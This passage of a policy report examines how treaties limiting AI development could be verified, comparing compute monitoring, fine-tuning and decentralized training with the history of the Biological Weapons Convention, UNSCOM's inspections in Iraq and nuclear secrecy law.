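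Inspectors could take the initiative by questioning several engineers separately about the same training run and comparing their answers with one another and with the logs. A well-prepared liar may still go undetected, and better lie detectors would be open to abuse. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but their findings would be hard for other governments to check. Insiders may also speak up late, as they did about the Soviet biological and Novichok programmes.

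### Prototypes and a joint paper in 2026

Verification hardware began to move beyond research papers in 2026. Perrigo (2026), in the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo, the hardware company that hosted Kimpson's H200, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running inference on a rack of H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory is empty.

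A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where government-funded specialists try to defeat the monitoring. The specialists control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. Such tests matter more than demonstrations with a cooperative owner, because a treaty would have to work against a government that wanted to cheat. Both projects are tiny compared with a data center with 100,000 chips.

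The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss these methods. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

Researchers disagree about which of two rules to make verifiable first. An inference-only rule lets monitored chips run approved models but not train any, so any sign of training is a violation. The other rule allows training within agreed limits, which is arguably harder to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in starting with the inference-only rule and warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. If governments had tools only for that rule, they could verify that training had stopped but not that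 it was staying within agreed limits.

Chinese and Western researchers jointly address the political side of verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that each country could check, and describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and interviews fit under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof-based verification, and taps, sensors and chip features under infrastructure. They stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further testing with public authorities and industry.

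They also call for research that both countries can trust, which could matter as much as any single device. A government is unlikely to allow a gateway into its data centers if a rival country's engineers designed it alone. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their instruments. Baker's 2023 study recommends a similarly early start for AI. He would set up an incomplete system first, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted to.

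### Switching the chips off

Until such tools are ready, governments could use a much cruder check. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would then allow them to reopen.

Verifying that a chip is switched off is far easier than verifying what a running chip is computing. Inspectors could disconnect the power supply, seal the switches and racks, and leave cameras and meters behind, without needing to know anything about the owner's models or data. As with plutonium in a sealed container, nobody could use the chips without breaking a seal. Even idle chips draw a noticeable amount of power. Each idle A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 96 watts, so 100,000 of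 them would draw at least six megawatts.

Shutting down the chips would also stop all their lawful work, which would make such a treaty hard to accept and harder to maintain. Governments could reduce this loss by shutting down only part of a site. If inspectors sealed 8,000 of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, a 6% error on the remaining 2,000 could hide about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a month, a fifth of the original margin. The owner could still serve some customers, and inspectors would need to explain the work of fewer chips.

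## Why the biological weapons ban has no inspectors

Material accountancy works poorly for living agents because they multiply, unlike plutonium in a sealed drum or AI chips in a sealed rack. Thirty doublings turn one bacterial cell into about a billion, so a large stock can be grown from a sample too small to show up in any inventory. Destroying the stock therefore achieves little if the sample survives.

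The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no equivalent of the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in amounts that have no peaceful justification, but unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no lists of substances that companies must declare.

### Equipment, speed and intent

Inspectors can learn little from the equipment. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes grow, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley points out. Mahley (2001), the chief American negotiator, said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that the number kept changing. He said that far fewer plants make the ingredients of chemical agents, because these are toxic and corrosive and require recognisable equipment. An undeclared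 plant of that kind is suspicious in itself, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work.

Production can also be fast and small in scale. A government that could make an agent at short notice would not need to stockpile any, so inspectors might find only spare capacity, which lawful plants also have.

Even an inspector who found an agent would have to judge what it was for, because the BWC permits defensive research. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects that included a production facility for biological agents, a model of a biological bomb and plans to produce a new strain of anthrax. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* describes concerns that this work, which the US government called defensive, broke the convention. An inspector could have confirmed that the equipment existed,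 but not its purpose.

### A treaty signed without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States had already given up its own weapons, so it had little to lose from a treaty without inspections. Zelicoff notes in *An Impractical Protocol* that the resulting treaty was a short text of 15 articles with no formal system for monitoring compliance. The Soviet Union could also veto any UN Security Council investigation.

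Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and medicines and served as cover for the largest biological weapons programme in history. By the 1980s, Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

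An anthrax outbreak nearly exposed the programme ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April 1979, it killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980, but they had no right to investigate on site. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

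The dispute lasted until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city. They found that on one particular day most of the victims had been in a narrow zone stretching downwind from the military compound. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

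A right to inspect might have shortened that delay. Rosenberg (2001), in *Allergic Reaction*, argues that a formal demand for access in 1979 would have forced the Soviet government to refuse openly, and that the resulting attention might have restrained its later build-up. This is possible, but public American accusations did not stop the programme, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to request a challenge inspection.

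Western experts eventually saw some of the sites. In January 1991, British and American visitors to four Biopreparat institutes noticed equipment that made little sense for the civilian work their hosts described. In September 1992, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities, beginning with non-military ones. Several visits followed in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments could not agree on rules for military sites, and the arrangement lapsed. Western inspectors never entered the Russian military's main biological laboratories, so the visits provide little evidence about what inspectors could have found there.

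### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

In 1991 the BWC's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was feasible. The experts assessed 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Twelve of these, such as surveying scientific publications, collecting data on transfers and taking satellite images, could be done from outside a facility. The other nine, which included interviews, audits, sampling and continuous monitoring, needed people or instruments on site. VEREX concluded that no measure would be enough by itself, but that combinations could strengthen confidence in the treaty.

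Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages, and their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, states would declare the facilities most useful to a weapons programme. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could make further visits to clear up questions, including whether a state had failed to declare a site. As a last resort, a member could demand an investigation of a suspected violation.

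Inspectors on ordinary visits could not take samples, and the host government would control where they went. According to Rosenberg, the protocol's designers didn't expect such visits to produce proof. They wanted experienced inspectors to judge whether a plant's capabilities fitted its stated purpose, so that intelligence agencies could concentrate on the places that raised doubts.

### The American rejection and the replies

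On 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, Mahley announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. He described the proposed visits as a random sample of an almost random sample. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 200 and receives five visits a year. A weapons project placed at random among the 10,000 would have a 2% chance of being at a declared site, and each declared site would have a 2.5% chance of a visit that year. The project's chance of being visited that year would therefore be one in 2,000.

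Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence cited by Rosenberg, argued that a government violating the ban would prefer to work inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If that plant had to be declared, the government would have to move to a secret site, which is riskier and less convenient. Visits could therefore make a violation harder even if they never uncovered one.

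This reply holds only if the declared plants are the most useful ones. Mahley called the selection almost arbitrary, but the US government was partly responsible for that. It had insisted on exemptions for biodefence facilities and opposed the declaration of production plants other than those making vaccines. Rosenberg, a strong supporter of the protocol, also blames the US government for the ban on sampling and for the hosts' control over access.

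| American objection | Reply from the protocol's supporters |
|---|---|
| Visits would not catch or deter a violator | They would drive secret work out of convenient commercial plants and give intelligence agencies leads |
| Inspectors could learn business secrets | The draft was less intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had accepted |
| Inspectors could learn biodefence secrets | The draft already exempted many defence facilities |
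| The protocol would weaken export controls | It contained only guidelines, and each state would decide how to apply them |

The objection about business secrets was the weakest. In September 2000 Mahley had told Congress that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". Other governments had also reported on 12 trial visits, concluding each time that companies could protect their confidential information. The trials are less convincing as evidence that inspectors could detect violations, because none of the reported visits is known to have tested whether inspectors could find a hidden weapons project. Most of the governments that ran the trials were also American allies, many of which wanted a stronger protocol.

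Belgium, speaking for the European Union and 11 associated countries, rejected the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, according to the Acronym Institute. No government tried to complete the protocol without the United States. The talks might have failed anyway, since China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had significant objections of their own. One delegation wanted members to dissolve their separate export control arrangements once the protocol took effect, which the United States and its allies would never have accepted.

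### The talks since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the BWC's members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel saw a political opportunity after more than twenty years of American reluctance, but added that no expert expected AI to close the verification gap by itself.

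The proposal has had little visible follow-up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that no fact sheet or working paper accompanied the speech. At a side event in Geneva that December, American officials suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. The main address mentioned verification only in its last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Such software could help analysts sort information, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

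Despite its praise, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting the same week. The working group also missed its deadline and had to schedule three more sessions for 2026.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That agreement is provisional because the group works by consensus, so any member can still reject the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls, which also divided the negotiators in 2001, remain deeply contested.

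As of 5 December 2026, the group had one five-day session left. An agreement there would still not create an inspectorate, because the draft proposes another working group, open to all members, to develop possible measures for compliance and verification. Members are due to consider the report at a review conference in 2027, and the next is not due until 2032. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

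### What growth medium revealed in Iraq

The best evidence that inspectors can expose a biological weapons programme comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq said its military biology had consisted of ten people doing basic research. In late 1994, UNSCOM tried to account for all the equipment Iraq had acquired and all the growth medium, the nutrient material in which laboratories grow microbes. Growth medium doesn't multiply as microbes do, so inspectors can compare the amount bought with the amount used.

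In 1988 an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, supposedly for hospital laboratories, according to an April report by the United Nations (1995). Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the shipment would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, and it did not include the types they used most.

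Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, but 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, no medium had gone to areas without riots, and nobody had replaced the losses even though tonnes of the same material remained in good condition. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. It also claimed that the order had been a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about more purchases in 1989 and 1990.

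The Middle East Policy Council calls the discovery of these imports the first breakthrough. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the discovery strengthened existing suspicions about Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said produced animal feed. UNSCOM then inspected sites and interviewed more than 50 Iraqi personnel.

Iraq's admissions came in stages, as the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes. On 1 July 1995 Iraq acknowledged an offensive programme but denied having put any agents into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run much of Iraq's weapons work, left the country, and he later received asylum in Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted earlier that month and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM then obtained a large collection of documents. Accounting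 therefore helped secure the first admission before the general left, but the evidence of finished weapons emerged only afterwards.

UNSCOM's experience also shows how much work such inspections take. By October 1995 it was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Its teams had made more than 150 biological inspections or visits in six months, a faster rate in one country than the OPCW's 200 industrial inspections in all of 2025. UNSCOM could arrive without notice, install cameras and fly over sites, and Iraq was under economic sanctions. Even so, Iraq did not make its first admission until more than four years after the Security Council demanded disclosure.

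UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for production and use of growth medium in July 1995 to explain the missing tonnes. In its final assessment (United Nations, 1999), it said it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. Iraq had relied on foreign suppliers, so inspectors had an independent source of information about its purchases. A country with a large biotechnology industry of its own would leave fewer such records.

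### Unverifiable, or left unverified?

Fluegel reports that some BWC experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. Others regard the missing inspectorate as a political choice. The two sides often apply different standards for verification. In 2001, the US government considered a treaty verifiable only if monitors could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat. Rosenberg accepts that the BWC cannot meet that standard, but says the protocol wasn't designed to. She wanted a system that would make violations riskier and more difficult.

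The remaining disagreement is whether such a modest system would be worth its drawbacks. Mahley said that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce "useful, accurate, or complete information". Inspections in Iraq did produce useful information, but it was incomplete. How much inspectors can find depends largely on the size of the weapons programme.

| Scale of activity | Evidence it leaves | Historical record |
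|---|---|---|
| National programme with production plants and munitions | Many staff, large purchases, documents, test sites | Defectors exposed the Soviet programme; UN inspectors and a defector exposed Iraq's |
| One production site with a civilian explanation | Equipment and supplies that don't fit the stated purpose | Inspectors suspected Al Hakam before Iraq admitted its role |
| Laboratory-scale work | Little that differs from medicine or ordinary research | The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted nine biological attacks, which came to light only after its sarin attacks |

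All nine of the cult's biological attacks failed, despite its money and trained staff. Work at that scale may escape inspectors, but it is less likely to produce a weapon that changes the course of a war. The argument for a modest system is therefore strongest if the aim is to stop armies from building arsenals. It is weaker if a small group can do comparable harm, which advances in biotechnology may be making more likely.

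Daley argues that the protocol failed partly because of ordinary disputes over business secrets, biodefence and exports, which the nature of biotechnology made harder to settle. Wan and colleagues find that treaties among many states tend to have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception to this tendency.

On the evidence, the BWC has no inspectors because governments chose not to have any, though the nature of biology would prevent any inspectorate from confirming that every laboratory complied. Governments could have required declarations and visits for large production sites, where a mismatch between equipment and purpose is easiest to notice. They have never tried this under the BWC, so nobody knows how well it would work. It would leave laboratory-scale work largely unchecked, and limits on AI could have a similar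 gap if small computing workloads mattered as much as large ones.

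## Fine-tuning, inference and training spread over many sites

Small computing workloads can matter a great deal. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through hard problems step by step before it answers. DeepSeek built it by further training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, mainly through reinforcement learning, or trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts this extra training at 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000, excluding earlier experiments on a smaller model. During training, an early version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition to solving 77.9%.

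### What a small amount of fine-tuning can add

DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 with 147,000 chip-hours of extra training. It used 512 chips, which draw about half a megawatt and could have done all of this work in 12 days. DeepSeek's own technical report, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 itself, which would have taken seven and a half months on the same 512 chips. The extra training therefore accounted for about 5% of the computing behind R1.

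To convert chip-hours into FLOP, one has to guess how busy the chips were. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's top speed, which for an H800 is about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The extra training then comes to

$$147{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times (0.05\ \text{to}\ 0.20) \approx 3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{to}\ 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

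*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total, four times its proposed limit for new models. Its limit for further training of an existing model is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which might have allowed the further training that made R1 good at mathematics.

Useful fine-tuning can be much smaller still. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that researches a question and writes up what it finds. The agent's reinforcement learning took 750 chip-hours, or about four days on eight A100s, and the whole budget was about $1,700. DR Tulu, an earlier agent of the same kind, cost more than $30,000. Neither the eight-chip run nor R1's extra training would fall under Baker and colleagues' scheme, which starts at thousands of chips running for months.

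### When later training stops being small

Developers are spending more on fine-tuning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with spending on pretraining. Seven months later, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributed major gains in capability to increased spending on reinforcement learning.

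The clearest figures come from Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool. It built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. A Cursor employee quoted in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) said roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor said 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

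If that total includes Moonshot's own run, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had. If Kimi K2.5 also took about as much compute as R1, Cursor used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would take 20,000 H100s at least a month. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site of that size. Cursor is probably not typical, because it did not have to train a base model. Still, the two cases suggest that the first gains from fine-tuning take little compute and that later gains need enough chips for inspectors to notice them.

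A limit on the largest run also leaves out most of a developer's computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares, the figures are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP may be higher.

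### Why the same chips run and train models

To answer a request, chips multiply the text by the model's weights, layer by layer, to predict what comes next. Training starts with the same calculation. The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the prediction's error, which takes about twice as much computing as the first step. Neither step needs a special chip, so most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, and inspectors would have to check any claim that a data center does only inference. Some companies sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train on those too, and would prefer chips designed to prevent it.

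Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, because it consists largely of inference. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Software gave every answer a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, mostly for being correct, and compared it with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

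Suppose correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The chips then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 of these steps and generated more than five million answers, some of which could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers before its weights are adjusted, and everything before the adjustment is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that writing the answers takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, because memory speed limits the chips. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the American company Prime Intellect, the machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights, so an inspector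 would correctly have classified about 80% of the work as inference. To enforce an inference-only rule, inspectors would have to detect the weight adjustments or trace how the answers were used.

A model's answers can also become training data for a different model. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1's development, and they then reasoned better than the standard versions. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to imitate it. Those exchanges involved only inference on Anthropic's side.

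### The comparison with an enrichment plant

Inspectors face a similar problem at civilian uranium enrichment plants. Reactor fuel contains about 4% uranium-235 and bomb material about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Enriching natural uranium to 4% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. R1's base model accounted for an even larger share of the total work, at 95% of the computing.

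The IAEA can tolerate such plants because its measurements and particle samples can reveal enrichment above the declared level. The operator would also have to repeat the enrichment for every bomb. Fine-tuning leaves no comparable trace, and it only has to succeed once because the developer can copy the resulting file.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch a change of use. The IAEA assumes a state would need 7–10 days to turn uranium metal into bomb parts. A data center with 10,000 H800s could have done R1's extra training in about 15 hours if the work had spread perfectly across the chips. Occasional visits would be too slow, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

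### Longer answers instead of larger runs

Developers can also get better results from a finished model without training it further. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the competition problems when it gave one answer to each, and 86.7% when it wrote 16 answers and the most common one counted. The second method removed two-fifths of the failures but used 16 times as much computing per problem.

Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning and longer answers rather than from larger pretraining runs. If this continues, a limit on training FLOP will cover less and less of what makes models capable. But pretraining may have slowed only because all spending on compute has become harder to increase, in which case large runs would regain their importance once budgets allowed. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* provides some evidence for this, since it announced that the company was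 training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

Negotiators could also count reinforcement learning towards the FLOP total, as some proposals do. Inference would be harder to count, because its total keeps growing for as long as anyone uses the model. A rule to limit inference would have to cap the number of chips instead.

### Training over slow links

Developers usually train a model inside one data center because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. If several sites each train a copy of the model on different text, they normally have to combine their corrections after every step. Epoch AI calculates that doing this over home internet connections would take 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

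Newer methods need far less communication. In one called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to several hundred steps before the sites combine their results. Sites can also send only their largest corrections, rounded to a few bits, and carry the remainder over to the next exchange.

Covenant-72B is the largest completed run of this kind that researchers have documented, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, also names it as the largest. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe how at least 70 participants helped to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and spending 70 seconds exchanging corrections they had compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time,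 compared with 82.1% in INTELLECT-1, a much smaller run from 2024.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. On standard tests it did roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center on nearly twice as much text. The method therefore works at this scale, but Covenant-72B was far behind the frontier, since Llama 2 dates from 2023.

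Time spent waiting is only part of the loss. Sites that combine their results less often also learn less from each operation. Epoch AI cites experiments with DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern held for *n* sites, the penalty would be

$$1.5^{\log_8 n}$$

or 2.25 for 64 sites and about 6 for 10,000. Nobody has tested it at anything like the higher number.

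Another approach divides the model itself among the sites. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a model with 100 billion weights on 48 A100s in five American data centers, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent single site. His team only set out to show that the system worked, and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At the speed they achieved, training on Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years.

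Large companies are interested in the same methods for a different reason. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google system for training across distant data centers that keeps working when hardware fails. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so inspectors could easily find them all, but they would then have to work out that the sites were training the same model.

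### How far spread-out training could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI doubts that the rates will hold, because such projects have to attract the chips they need. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could complete a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's earlier range, so it isn't evidence that the rapid growth has continued.

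In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (March 2025), one researcher called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Training across several small data centers might be feasible, according to the article. The runs since then fit both judgements and suggest that adapting an existing model is easier. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports results over slow links that match or exceed those of training without compression.

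Training Covenant-72B used about half the compute allowed by the strictest proposed limit on new models, so this kind of training could already reach that limit. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would restrict how fast chips can communicate, and such restrictions become less effective as training needs less communication. Counting chips still helps, because each Covenant participant's eight B200s came to about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 16 above which Scher and colleagues would allow chips only in monitored facilities. A rule could also count the total number of chips working on one model, wherever they were.

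### What still has to be large

Deploying a model at scale takes many chips, even if training it did not. If a chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second and an AI agent uses 50, a million agents working around the clock would need 25,000 chips and about 25 megawatts, which is well within the range satellites can detect. The table compares this with the training runs. The power figures are approximate, and the FLOP figure for the agents assumes a model that uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does.

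| Activity | FLOP | Chip-days | Power while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC*'s research agent | Under 10<sup>21</sup> | 31 (A100) | A few kilowatts |
| Orion-100B | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 100 (A100) | 40 kilowatts |
| R1's extra training | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> | 6,100 (H800) | 0.5 megawatts |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 11,000 (B200) | 0.3 megawatts, over up to 20 sites |
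| R1's base model | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 116,000 (H800) | 4 megawatts if finished in 29 days |
| A million agents for one day | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 25,000 | 25 megawatts |

The need for chips is reassuring if the danger comes from millions of agents doing research, running cyberattacks or replacing workers, but less so if a few answers could do serious harm, because a single copy of a model needs few chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits in the memory of about 13 H100s, which together draw no more power than a small shop.

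Fine-tuning also depends on a strong base model. R1's extra training would have been of little use without DeepSeek-V3, and inspectors are much more likely to detect the training of a base model than what comes after it. Preventing new base models above a threshold would also limit what small-scale fine-tuning could achieve. Governments could go further and require developers to keep the weights of their most capable models in a few secure data centers. MIRI thinks that monitoring every deployed copy of a model might be feasible if developers did this.

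That protection doesn't extend to models whose weights are already public. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and anyone who downloaded them can keep using and changing them. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model published by a company in another country. The Decoder reported that Composer 2.5 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on coding benchmarks. A government could order companies to stop distributing a model, but inspectors could never confirm that every copy was gone. Each release therefore permanently raises the level from which fine-tuning can start, and a treaty could prevent only later releases.

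It is uncertain how much a small run could add to today's published models. R1-Zero improved so much partly because its base model had received little training of that kind. Newer models have usually received a lot, so the same 6,100 chip-days would probably achieve less.

### The resemblance to biological weapons

Published weights are the part of AI most like the agents that the Biological Weapons Convention bans, because anyone with one surviving copy can replace all the others. Fine-tuning a published model resembles laboratory-scale biology because it needs little equipment, and an inspector who found the equipment would still have to judge its purpose.

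AI is harder to scale up covertly than biology because running a model requires chips, which very few factories make, whereas bacteria multiply in a nutrient broth that many companies can make. Someone with a stolen or downloaded model can copy the file in hours but would still have to obtain 25,000 chips to run a million agents. AI inspectors could therefore estimate an upper limit on large-scale use by counting chips, a method biological inspectors don't have.

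At the smallest scale, AI may be harder to verify than biological weapons. A downloaded model works as soon as somebody runs it, while a biological agent is difficult to grow and spread, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks showed.

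## Algorithmic advances and nuclear weapon design information

A published model's weights are files on particular disks, but the method that produced them may be an idea that one researcher can explain to another in an afternoon. Such an algorithmic advance might be a better network design, a better way to choose training data or a way to adjust the weights with less computation.

Inspectors could not account for algorithmic advances or weapon design information as they do for nuclear material. A laboratory that sends a method to another still has it, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Two teams can also discover the same method independently, without changing any stock that inspectors could measure. Declaring a method in full would reveal it to the inspectors. A company could instead deposit a hash of the description, which would later prove that it had the method by a certain date.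 But inspectors could not tell from the hash what the method does, or what other methods the company left out.

### Secrecy from birth

Governments faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapon designs, and they relied mainly on secrecy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government releases it. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government file.

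In 1979 the government used this law against a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had based it on interviews and unclassified literature. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Robert Warren, a federal district judge in western Wisconsin, barred the magazine from printing the technical parts. He believed that no American court had issued such an order before. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. In the 1930s, for example, a French team working on the chain reaction left a basic point out of its equation, and no physicist noticed for about a year.

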